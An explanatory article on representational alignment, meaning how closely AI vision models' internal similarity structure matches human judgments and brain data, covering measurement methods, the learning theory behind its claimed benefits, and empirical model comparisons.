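# Consequences of aligning AI representations with human cognition

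## What it means for a model to represent the world as people do

An AI model turns a photograph, a word or a description of a situation into a long list of numbers, which it uses in all its later processing. Researchers call this list a *representation*. Brains form representations too, as patterns of activity across many neurons. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems, here a model and people, treat the same things as similar and different. If a model's numbers for a dog are close to its numbers for a cat and far from its numbers for a bus, its representations match how most people would compare those three things.

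Models vary considerably in how closely they match people, and researchers disagree about what follows from a close match. Some claim that closely matched models generalise better, are easier to understand, can learn human values more safely and make better scientific instruments. There are also worries that these models take on human biases, and that models which all resemble people will resemble one another too, including in their mistakes. Some experiments find no effect. Nobody can observe a person's representations directly, so judging these claims requires care about what researchers measure when they call a model "aligned".

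### Inferring what people represent

In a brain region with 1,000 neurons, each neuron's activity can be treated as one coordinate, so the region's response to a photograph of a dog is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and its response to a cat is another point. The same description applies to an artificial neural network, with units in place of neurons. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) argue in *Representational geometry* that the arrangement of these points defines the representation. Later stages of processing can easily group things that lie close together and ignore the differences between them. What a system learns about dogs should therefore carry over most readily to whatever lies near dogs in this space, which is the basic reason to expect alignment to have consequences.

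Researchers can read a model's coordinates directly, though they have to choose which layer of the network to use, but they have to infer people's coordinates from evidence. The oldest approach is to ask people how similar things are. Participants rate the similarity of two pictures, or arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are closer together. A statistical procedure then finds an arrangement of points that fits their answers.

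Ratings are hard to compare between people because one person's "7 out of 10" may be another's 5. The *odd-one-out task* avoids this problem. A participant sees three pictures and picks the one that least belongs, which implies that the other two are the closest pair. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that people also don't have to judge *how* similar two things seem. Some choices are easy (cat, dog, candelabra) and others are harder (knife, table, candelabra).

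Brain recordings are the other main source. Functional MRI tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields with much finer timing. Both methods yield a pattern of activity for each picture.

Similarity judgments and brain recordings give somewhat different pictures of how people represent objects. In a comparison that Kriegeskorte and Kievit review, both people's judgments and activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. The judgments also separated humans from other animals and natural from man-made objects. The kind of similarity being asked about matters too. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* distinguishes between looking alike, being the same kind of thing and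 appearing in the same settings. "The human representation" therefore always refers to the particular evidence someone collected.

### Comparing two systems

A scan of a brain region might give a few hundred measurements per picture and a model layer a few thousand, and no particular unit in the model corresponds to any particular spot in the brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out a way around this problem. *Representational similarity analysis* compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise similarities between the same items. It goes like this:

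1. Show both systems the same items and record the pattern each item produces.
2. Within each system, compute how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of items, for instance as 1 minus the correlation between them. This fills a square table with one row and one column per item.
3. Correlate the two tables.

Both tables have the same rows and columns, so they can be compared without matching neurons to model units. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend a rank correlation for this comparison. It uses only the order of the pairs, from most to least alike, so it does not assume that distances in a brain scan and in a model grow in proportion. The tables can come from almost anything, including brain activity, a model layer, ratings, and how often people confuse two objects.

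A *similarity triplet* is a smaller unit of comparison. It is a question about three items: is the first closer to the second than to the third? Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, define a system's whole representation of a set of objects as its answers to all such questions. For $n$ objects there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{2}$$

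of them, because one can choose the first object in $n$ ways and then a pair from those remaining in $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ ways. (Swapping the second and third object only flips the answer, so it does not make a new question.) Representational alignment is then the share of questions on which the two systems agree.

Four objects, a dog, a cat, a bus and a truck, give 4 × 3 × 2 / 2 = 12 questions. Here are made-up distances for a person and a model:

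| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 3 | 8 |
| bus–truck | 4 | 9 |
| dog–truck | 7 | 7 |
| dog–bus | 8 | 11 |
| cat–truck | 9 | 12 |
| cat–bus | 10 | 10 |

The person sorts mainly by kind, separating animals from vehicles. The model places the dog closest to the truck, which could happen if both photographs had the same road in the background. The two sets of distances use different scales, but only the order within each column matters.

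| Which is closer? | Person | Model | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the dog: cat or bus | cat | cat | yes |
| to the dog: cat or truck | cat | truck | no |
| to the dog: bus or truck | truck | truck | yes |
| to the cat: dog or bus | dog | dog | yes |
| to the cat: dog or truck | dog | dog | yes |
| to the cat: bus or truck | truck | bus | no |
| to the bus: truck or dog | truck | truck | yes |
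| to the bus: truck or cat | truck | truck | yes |
| to the bus: dog or cat | dog | cat | no |
| to the truck: bus or dog | bus | dog | no |
| to the truck: bus or cat | bus | bus | yes |
| to the truck: dog or cat | dog | dog | yes |

The person and the model agree on 8 of the 12 triplet questions, so their alignment is about 0.67. Other measures give different scores for the same distances. The four objects make four possible odd-one-out trials, and the person and the model pick the same object in two of them (the bus from dog, cat and bus; the cat from cat, bus and truck), which is 50%. The rank correlation between the two columns of distances is 0.66. These scores are hard to interpret without their chance levels. Guessing gets half of the triplet questions right but only a third of the odd-one-out trials, and the expected correlation between two unrelated tables is zero.

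Measures of alignment are not interchangeable, even when their chance levels are known. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) reports correlations from −0.48 to 0.61 between one measure and several others.

### THINGS and the noise ceiling

Much of the work on images relies on THINGS, a public database of 26,107 photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object that people can name in American English, from animals and food to tools and vehicles. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, added 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 online workers. For each judgment, a worker saw three objects side by side and clicked on the odd one out. The researchers told workers to focus on the object but did not tell them what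 should make one odd. Workers typically answered in just under three seconds.

Asking about every possible set of three would have taken 1.06 billion judgments, so the collection covers less than half a percent of them. That was enough for Hebart and colleagues to fit a statistical model that summarises the judgments well. The model describes each object by 66 numbers, many of them easy to name (how animal-related the object is, how colourful, whether it is a dessert), and it predicted about 64% of choices on sets of three that were not used to fit it.

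They also recorded brain activity for thousands of THINGS photographs, using MRI for three people and MEG for four others. The judged similarities matched brain activity best in higher visual areas, and the match emerged within about a tenth of a second of the picture appearing. Online workers' quick similarity judgments therefore reflect something about how the brain sorts objects.

To get a model's answer on the same task, Muttenthaler and colleagues take its representations of the three pictures, which are lists of numbers, and compute the cosine of the angle between each pair. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The pair with the highest cosine counts as the closest, and the remaining picture is the model's odd one out. This tests the model's representations because the researchers derive the choice directly from them, without the model performing the task.

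The 66-number summary's score of 64% is close to the best a model can be expected to reach, because people disagree with one another. Suppose 25 people see the same three pictures and 17 of them choose the candelabra. A model that always gives the same answer for those pictures can match at most 17 of the 25 people, or 68%. The *noise ceiling* is an estimate of that best score, given how much people disagree. For THINGS, estimates from sets of 1,000 repeated trials put it between 67% and 69%. A model that scores 60% is thus about eight points below the ceiling.

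The same idea applies to representational similarity analysis, where Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds for the ceiling. Correlating each participant's table with the average of all participants' tables gives a slightly high estimate, because the average includes that participant. Leaving the participant out of the average gives a slightly low one. If the best model falls below this range, the model needs improvement. If it reaches the range but the range is low, the next step is to get better data.

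Some of the variation counted as noise in the ceiling comes from real differences between people. When Hebart and colleagues gave the same person the same trial twice, the ceiling rose to 86%, though the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and memory may have helped. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* describes a participant who arranged objects by shape while the others arranged them by category. That participant's judgments resembled the output of a simple image-processing model more than they resembled anyone else's. Most participants in that study agreed fairly well, but a model that aligns closely with "people" still matches an average. For THINGS, that average comes from online workers judging objects with common American English names.

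### Same outputs, same values?

Two systems can give identical answers but work very differently inside. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which put a list in the same order by quite different steps. Image models show a similar but less exact pattern. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many models and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.099) between how accurately they label photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, and how often they match human odd-one-out choices.

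A model can also represent things as a person does and still give different answers, because its output depends on both its representations and the mapping from them to an answer. If a model had exactly the person's distances from the example above, but the labels "dog" and "cat" were swapped in its final step, it would call every dog a cat.

A more serious confusion arises from the word "alignment", which in AI safety usually means *value alignment*, or whether an AI system pursues what people want it to pursue. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call a model "human-aligned" if it has high representational alignment, regardless of its goals. Such a model could still have goals that people don't want, just as a poisoner could classify chemicals exactly as a toxicologist does but want to use them to harm people.

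Representing the world as people do may still be linked to sharing their values. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a 16th-century alchemist meeting a 21st-century chemist. Both know the same materials well, but they categorize them so differently that they would struggle to explain to each other what they want, or to learn from an experiment they watch together. On this view, a shared way of representing the world is a precursor to expressing common values. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that human-like representations could at least prepare a model for more targeted interventions on its values. Neither argument implies that a model with human-like representations will have good values.

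### Measuring, bridging and increasing alignment

Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning have studied these questions under a dozen names. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues reviewed work from the three fields and sorted it by goal.

- **Measuring** alignment means finding out how similar two systems already are. Cognitive scientists have done this for word meanings across 41 languages, and neuroscientists for the visual cortex of humans and monkeys.
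- **Bridging** means bringing two representation spaces into a shared one so that researchers can compare or combine them directly. Neuroscientists do this to pool brain scans from different people, and engineers to connect a model of images with a model of text.
- **Increasing** alignment means changing at least one of the systems so that it resembles the other more, for example by retraining a vision model on human similarity judgments.

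Studies that increase a model's alignment can tell us more about the consequences of alignment than studies that only measure it. If a researcher measures the alignment of many existing models and finds that the human-like ones also learn faster, that is only a correlation, because the models also differ in other ways, such as their training data. Raising the alignment of one model and observing what changes comes much closer to showing a cause, although the retraining may alter other things too.

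The same survey breaks a typical study into five parts that the researcher controls: the items shown, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, the representations inferred from those measurements, and the formula that turns the representations into a score. A claim that a model is "72% aligned with humans" is incomplete unless all five are stated.

The organisers of a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference posed the question of consequences in the form this literature now uses. Their programme, Re-Align's *ICLR 2024 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2024), invited work on the "consequences (positive, neutral, and negative) of representational alignment" and on its connection to behaviour and value alignment. A year later, in Re-Align's *ICLR 2025 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2025), they conceded that there was little consensus on which measure best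 identifies similarity between systems.

Interest in representational alignment has grown quickly. In ICLR's *Representational Alignment (Re⁴-Align)* (2026), the organisers counted 303 submissions to the conference on related topics in 2024, 443 in 2025 and 688 in 2026, an average rise of 51% a year. The conference also grew over that period, so the subject's share of submissions may not have increased. Re-Align's *ICLR 2026 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2026) shifted the emphasis from how to measure alignment to what researchers can conclude from observing it, particularly whether it lets them intervene on a system's behaviour or steer how a model applies its knowledge.

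## Why theory predicts that alignment helps learning, and when it does not

The main theoretical argument that alignment helps learning comes from Sucholutsky and Griffiths. In their example, an alchemist would learn little from a chemist's experiment because he groups materials in ways that don't match how they react, so he would expect the same result from the wrong substances. To turn this into a prediction, they replace the pair with a teacher and a student who communicate only through similarity triplets, and count how many answers the student needs.

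### Placing a new object

The teacher and the student know the same *n* objects. The teacher then sees a new one, say a fox, and the student must work out where it belongs among the others. The student can ask only triplet questions, such as whether the fox is closer to the dog than to the bus.

We can picture the student's representations as points on a map. The question about the dog and the bus corresponds to a line halfway between them, and the answer shows which side of the line the fox is on. Each answer rules out part of the map, until one small region remains. From any point in that region, the known objects have the same order from nearest to farthest.

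Jamieson and Nowak's *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* gives a formula for the number of regions. For ten objects on a flat map, there are 916 regions, far fewer than the 3.6 million possible orderings of ten objects. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities, so the student needs at least ten answers to identify one of the 916 regions. For *n* objects in *d* dimensions, the minimum number of answers grows in proportion to *d* log *n*.

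The student has to choose its questions well to get near this minimum. *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), by the same two researchers, describes a method that needs only slightly more than *d* log *n* answers on average, because it picks each question based on the earlier answers. If the student picked questions at random, it would need to ask almost every possible question.

Models usually learn from labels instead of triplets, but each label implies a set of triplet answers. As Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, the label "tiger" implies that a picture is closer to tiger than to zebra, closer to tiger than to horse, and so on. Learning a new category then amounts to finding where its centre lies. A student that needs fewer triplet answers should therefore need fewer labelled examples, so the argument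 applies to *few-shot learning*, which means learning a new category from a handful of examples.

### The cost of misread answers

So far the student has interpreted every answer correctly. But the teacher answers using its own representations, and the student interprets the answers using different ones. Let ε be the probability that a triplet answer is false for the student when it is true for the teacher. If they agree on 90% of triplets, ε is 0.1.

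Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this as a noisy communication line. In the standard model, called a binary symmetric channel, a sender transmits a 0 or a 1 and the receiver gets the opposite with probability ε. The channel's *capacity* is the number of useful bits that each transmitted bit can deliver reliably:

$$C = 1 - H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

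*H* is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain the receiver is about whether a given bit flipped. This uncertainty removes *H* of the one bit in each answer. If ε = 0.1, then *H* = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469, which leaves a capacity of 0.531. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem shows that no method can communicate reliably at a higher rate. Each useful bit therefore requires at least 1/*C* answers, and the minimum number of answers needed to place the new object grows in proportion to *d* log *n* / *C*.

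| Triplets on which they agree | ε | Capacity | Answers needed, relative to perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.531 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.278 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.531 | 1.9 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As alignment falls, the number of answers the student needs rises slowly at first and then steeply. The person and the model in the earlier four-object example agreed on two-thirds of triplets, so the student would need about 12 times as many answers as with perfect alignment. At 50% agreement the student can't learn, because a "yes" from the teacher is as likely to mean "no" as "yes" in the student's representations.

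The proof compares only the minimum number of answers each student could need. To show that a badly aligned student actually needs more answers than a well aligned one, Sucholutsky and Griffiths would also have to show that the well aligned student can get close to its minimum. Jamieson and Nowak's method gets that close when every answer is correct. They also have a version that tolerates errors, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths don't show that any method reaches the minimum for misaligned representations.

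### Why strong disagreement can help

The bottom half of the table mirrors the top half. If ε is 0.9, the student can reverse every answer, and then only 10% are wrong. A graph of learning performance against alignment should therefore be U-shaped, with the worst performance at 50% agreement. Raising a model's alignment can thus make it learn more slowly, for example if agreement rises from 10% to 40%.

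The student has to know that the answers are reversed. It could find out by asking about objects that it and the teacher both already know, but many learning methods don't do this. For example, some models give each new picture the label of the most similar labelled example. If such a model's representations are the reverse of the teacher's, the pictures it represents as most similar to its one labelled dog may be buses, and it will label them as dogs. The teacher's answers contain enough information to avoid this mistake, but the model doesn't use it.

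A model whose representations are unrelated to people's will agree with them on about half of all triplets, which is the worst possible score for learning. To learn better by disagreeing with people, a model would have to reverse most triplets, for instance by placing most dogs closer to buses than to other dogs.

The theory therefore predicts that more alignment should always help above 50% agreement. If models at 55% learned faster than models at 65%, the results would contradict the theory, even though a graph of them might look U-shaped. This distinction matters for the test that Sucholutsky and Griffiths ran on 491 vision models.

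Their paper also contains a misprint that could confuse anyone who applies the theory. Definition 3.6 is meant to define misalignment, but the printed formula gives the probability that the teacher and student *agree* on a triplet. Everywhere else, the paper uses the same symbol for the probability that they disagree, which is zero for perfect alignment. The misprint does not affect the U-shape, because ε and 1 − ε give the same capacity.

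### Errors with a common cause

A binary symmetric channel flips each bit independently of the others. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) makes the same assumption about mistakes in human similarity judgments. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a bored worker who sometimes clicks on the wrong picture, but less reasonable for differences between two representations, which tend to have systematic causes. If a model places a dog next to a truck because both photographs show a road, it will probably also answer questions about other photographs with roads incorrectly.

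The student also cannot correct such an error by asking again, because its representations are fixed and it will misread the same answer in the same way. Repeating a question could help if the errors were random. With ten known objects and ε = 0.3, the formula requires more than 80 answers, but the student can ask only 45 different questions about the new object.

Errors with a common cause can be better or worse for the student than independent ones. A student that detects that roads cause the errors can correct many answers at once, so it may need fewer than the formula suggests. A student that treats the errors as random will wrongly assume that they cancel out.

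The average ε can also be misleading when ε varies widely between objects. Suppose a model matches people perfectly on questions about four-fifths of objects and is at chance on the rest. Its average ε is 0.1, so the formula predicts that it needs 1.9 times as many answers for any new object. But it would need no extra answers for most new objects, and it could never learn the ones that resemble the remaining fifth.

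### Robustness, and what "sufficient" means

Sucholutsky and Griffiths extend the argument to two kinds of robustness. One is to *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later meets. They describe a shift as a movement of the category centres and measure a model's sensitivity by the share of triplet answers that change as a result. If the teacher's answers stay the same, they expect robustness to follow the same U-shape as few-shot learning. They do not prove this separately, and the inequality in their formal statement is reversed, so as printed it implies that medium alignment is the most robust.

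The other is robustness to *adversarial examples*, inputs chosen to fool a model. The theory predicts a steady benefit from alignment here, not a U-shape. Sucholutsky and Griffiths define an adversarial example as the object on which the teacher and student disagree most, and prove that students who disagree less with the teacher on average also disagree less in this worst case. The proof again assumes independent errors, which is especially doubtful here because attackers look for weaknesses that fool a model consistently.

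They conclude that alignment with people is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data, robustness and good generalisation. In the theory, high alignment is sufficient because the student loses little of what the teacher communicates. It isn't necessary, because a student with reversed representations can do just as well if it flips the answers. The theory also covers only information that comes from the teacher. A model might need few labels because it has already learned useful distinctions from other data, whether or not people make the same ones.

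### When the teacher is wrong

In the formula, ε only compares the student's representations with the teacher's, so no term measures whether either matches the world. Two alchemists with identical representations would have ε = 0. One could teach the other with as few answers as possible, and the student would learn all of the teacher's mistakes. Sucholutsky and Griffiths accept this limit and expect alignment with people to help to the extent that people represent the world accurately. They don't expect people to do so in areas such as protein folding.

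A later paper, *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024), separates the teacher's mistakes from its misalignment with the student. The teacher sees items arranged on a grid and has its own labels for them, which may be wrong. It reveals one labelled example from each category. The student sees the same items in a different arrangement and has to label the rest. The researchers can then separately vary how many labels the teacher gets wrong and how far the two arrangements differ.

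They tried this with simulated students and with 480 people taught by machines. The people learned about as well from a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 as from one that was wrong 40% of the time but had an alignment of 0.8. (They scored alignment by how far items had moved on the grid, so these numbers don't correspond to values of ε.) The benefit of alignment was less consistent when each category filled a column of the grid, an arrangement that people did not seem to expect.

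The teachers' errors in this study were random, but people's mistakes often come from how they represent things, and a student that represents things the same way may repeat them. Research on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a more capable model learns from a less capable one's labels, addresses this problem more directly. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) use the weaker model as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI, and ask how much worse the student does with the teacher's labels than with correct ones. In their analysis, this gap depends on what the student can represent and the teacher can't. For example, suppose a teacher labels bat recordings by species but can't hear ultrasound. A student that can detect ultrasound will learn from those labels to ignore it, even if it is the best clue to the species.

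If the student can represent only what the teacher can, this loss disappears, but so does the chance of doing better than the teacher. A result in Li and Cai's *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes this precise for a simple case, in which the student fits a linear function to fixed features and has unlimited data. Let *A* be the part of the correct answer that the student's features can't express. Split the teacher's error into a part the student can express, *E*<sub>in</sub>, and a part it can't, *E*<sub>out</sub>. With all of these measured as average squared errors,

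$$\text{teacher's error} = E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{student's error} = E_{\text{in}} + A$$

The student copies the errors it can express and filters out the others, so it beats the teacher whenever *E*<sub>out</sub> is larger than *A*. If both use the same features, *E*<sub>out</sub> equals *A* and the student is as wrong as its teacher. The teacher's overall accuracy therefore doesn't determine how well the student will do. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the teacher's average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

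Some difference between teacher and student can therefore be useful. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives the example of recognising a car's brand from either its logo or its overall design. If the teacher relies on design and has learned from a few noisy examples, its mistakes will be linked to design features. For a student that relies on logos, these mistakes act like random noise, which averages out as the student sees more examples. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, likewise prove, for a form of linear regression, that a student can outperform its teacher if the student's built-in assumptions fit the correct answer better.

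These results come from simplified mathematical models and use no human similarity judgments, so they can't show how often human-aligned models copy people's mistakes. They do explain why moderate disagreement has no benefit in the original theory. That theory assumes the teacher is always right, so misreading an answer can only hurt the student's learning. If the teacher is sometimes wrong, disagreement can also keep the student from copying an error.

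It may be hard to tell which of these is happening. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical but the correct answers differ, so that the student does better than a given teacher in one situation and worse in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two, so someone has to check at least some of the answers independently.

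## Comparisons of existing models with people

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested their theory on 491 existing image-recognition models. Studies of this kind can cover hundreds of models because they require no retraining, but they can only show correlations.

### The test on 491 vision models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared models with people using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 participants on six sets of images. They gave each model three alignment scores, each averaged over the six sets: the Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the similarities; the Spearman correlation, which compares only their order; and triplet agreement. The Spearman and triplet scores gave nearly the same ranking of models (they correlate at 0.992), while the Pearson and triplet scores correlate at 0.824.

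The researchers tested few-shot learning on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with between 1 and 80 labelled examples per category. They left each model unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its representations of the examples, so the result depends on how useful those representations already were. To measure robustness, they used existing scores on three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains unedited photographs that most models misclassify, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and statues of ImageNet's categories, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.

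They then compared the five most aligned models, the five closest to the average and the five least aligned. The table gives the share of images that each group labelled correctly.

| Test | Alignment measure | Most aligned five | Middle five | Least aligned five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Pearson | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-A | Triplets | 44.6% | 18.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet-R | Pearson | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
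| ImageNet-R | Triplets | 54.3% | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Pearson | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Triplets | 40.3% | 29.9% | 37.0% |

The most aligned models won every comparison, and the least aligned beat the middle group. Few-shot learning on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern.

These averages exaggerate the role of alignment because they don't control for the models' general accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs correlates at 0.81 with accuracy on ImageNet-A and has a weak U-shaped relationship with alignment. The middle group may therefore have done badly partly because its models were weaker in general.

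Sucholutsky and Griffiths addressed this by computing *partial correlations*, which relate alignment to performance after removing what ImageNet accuracy would predict. The relationship remained, but it was much weaker than in the table. For the three robustness tests, the partial correlations were between 0.15 and 0.24. Squaring them shows that alignment accounts for 2% to 6% of the remaining variation.

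The result for few-shot learning was stronger. Alignment explained about 20% of the variance in one-shot learning on CIFAR-100, where the model gets a single example of each category. The effect was smaller for greyscale pictures of clothing and smaller still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the images in the human data. So an alignment score for photographs of animals and furniture is a poor predictor of how a model will handle very different images.

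### Where the curve reaches its lowest point

The theory predicts a U-shape with its lowest point at 50% agreement on triplets. To look for a U-shape, Sucholutsky and Griffiths converted each model's alignment score *x* into

$$z^2 = \left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

where *μ* is the average score of the 491 models and *σ* is the standard deviation. An average model gets 0, and a model two standard deviations away gets 4, whether it lies above or below the average. A positive correlation between *z*² and performance therefore means that unusual models do better than average ones. That is a U-shape around the average model, wherever the average happens to be.

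This matches the theorem only if the average model agrees with people on about half of all triplets, the chance level. That would be surprising for networks trained on human category labels, since such networks tend to represent two dogs as more alike than a dog and a bus. If the average is well above half, the left side of the U contradicts the theory.

The paper does not report whether any model falls below one half. An appendix mentions older, weaker models with alignment "near 0.5" but doesn't specify which of the three measures it means. If the figure is triplet agreement, the dip is roughly where the theorem predicts. If it is a correlation, the dip is in the wrong place, because unrelated representations have a correlation of 0. For normally distributed similarities with correlation *r*, the expected triplet agreement is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to agreement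 on about two-thirds of triplets. Anyone with the individual models' triplet scores could check this by plotting them against performance and estimating the lowest point from the data.

One family of models, BEiT, may also account for much of the left side. BEiT models learn partly by filling in hidden patches of photographs. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that all four BEiT models on their list had very low alignment but high few-shot performance. These four could fill most of the five places in the least aligned group. Squaring gives such outliers extra influence, since a model three standard deviations from the average gets a *z*² of 9, compared with 1 for a model one standard deviation away.

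BEiT could have succeeded without the reversed representations that the theorem describes. The classifier fitted to each model can give large weights to the informative numbers in the representation and ignore the rest, whereas the alignment scores depend on every number. A model could contain everything needed to tell dogs from buses but have similarities that mostly reflect lighting or background. Such a model would score badly on alignment but well on few-shot learning. The theorem does not cover this case because its student learns only from comparisons of distance.

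The ImageNet-A results fit the theory somewhat better than the table makes it seem. The theory predicts a steady benefit from alignment for adversarial examples, but the middle group's dip is deepest on this test. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that the scoring may be responsible. Their theorem concerns all the triplets on which a model and people disagree, while ImageNet-A is scored only on whether the model gets the label right, and labelling may bring back the U-shape. With the correction for ImageNet accuracy, squaring the alignment scores weakened their relationship with ImageNet-A and slightly strengthened it for the other two robustness tests, as the theory would predict.

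There is therefore better evidence that the most aligned models have an advantage than that the least aligned ones do. Without evidence of models with alignment below one half, there is little reason to think that making a model less aligned would help it learn.

### More capable models are not always more human-like

Alignment and capability do not always rise together, so the distinction between them matters in practice. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 comparison of networks with human similarity judgments, larger networks did not reliably agree with people more often. The choice of architecture also mattered little, while the training data and objective had much more effect. Earlier results had suggested a closer link, since for some years networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to match recordings from primate brains more closely.

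Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) found a trade-off in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*. They studied vision transformers, a widely used type of image model, from a public collection of more than 50,000 that differ in size and training. Their human data came from TID2013, which applies 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths to 25 photographs, giving 3,000 pairs of original and distorted images. People had rated how visible each distortion was. The researchers tested whether distortions that people found more visible also changed a model's representation more.

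Models matched people less well when they were larger, were shown each training image more often, or were trained with stronger data augmentation (altered copies of the images) or stronger regularisation (techniques that stop a model from memorising its training data). All of these changes usually improve classification. Increasing the number of different images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images shown, counting repeats, stayed the same.

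Hernández-Cámara and colleagues attribute the effect of repeated viewing to overfitting, in which models fit their training images too closely. That doesn't explain why regularisation, which is meant to reduce overfitting, also lowered alignment. A simpler explanation is that classifiers learn to ignore distortions. A grainy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and augmentation trains a model to treat the altered copy like the original. People recognise the dog too, but they can also report the grain. The trade-off therefore concerns sensitivity to image quality and may not extend to judgments about which objects are alike.

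For object similarity, the most striking result comes from a study that trained its own networks. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, varied only the number of categories a network had to learn. They obtained the categories from an existing model in these steps:

1. Collect the model's representations of all the ImageNet training images.
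2. Find the direction along which these representations vary most, and split the images into two equal halves along it.
3. Split them again along the direction with the next most variation, which gives four classes, and continue up to 64.

They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels and compared them with networks trained on ImageNet's original 1,000 categories. The architecture, images and training procedure were the same. With eight classes, a label carries at most three bits of information about an image, rather than about ten with 1,000 classes.

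Networks trained on coarse categories, even as few as eight, matched human similarity judgments from THINGS much better than networks trained on 1,000 categories. They also matched those judgments better than every large pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv3, which learned from images without labels. The coarse networks matched high-level visual areas of human and macaque brains as well as the 1,000-category networks or better.

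Training networks on coarse categories was not enough by itself to produce a good match with brain activity. When Mehta and Bonner split the images by raw pixel values, which mainly separates bright pictures from dark ones and high contrast from low, the resulting networks matched brain activity less well than an untrained network did. Broad categories that they defined by hand or took from a hierarchy of word meanings gave results similar to the original ones.

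So little information suffices partly because three randomly chosen objects rarely belong to the same broad group. If the objects in THINGS fell into eight equally large groups, only 1 in 64 random sets of three would come from a single group. A model can therefore score well by getting the broad groups right, even if it can't distinguish a wolf from a husky. Such a model may agree poorly with people on the fine distinctions that a new category requires, even though the theory would predict fast learning from its high score. High alignment on THINGS is thus weak evidence that a model can learn from a few photographs to tell similar species apart.

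Other work finds that capability and alignment improve together. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, summarise earlier studies as showing that large models and diverse training data typically bring closer alignment. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, recent models equalled or exceeded human accuracy, and their pattern of successes across conditions was closer to the average human pattern than older networks' patterns were. These findings are compatible with the trade-off for distorted photographs, because a model can recognise objects in a more human-like way even as the distortions it registers become less like those people register.

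### Recognising objects by their outline

A model can also resemble people on ordinary photographs but not on altered ones. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published in *iScience* a comparison of people with more than 200 networks. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, an article by the German news agency dpa, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. In others, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept its details but destroyed its overall shape.

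The broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported that no network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and that all of them did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. In another experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animals easily, but most networks labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail.

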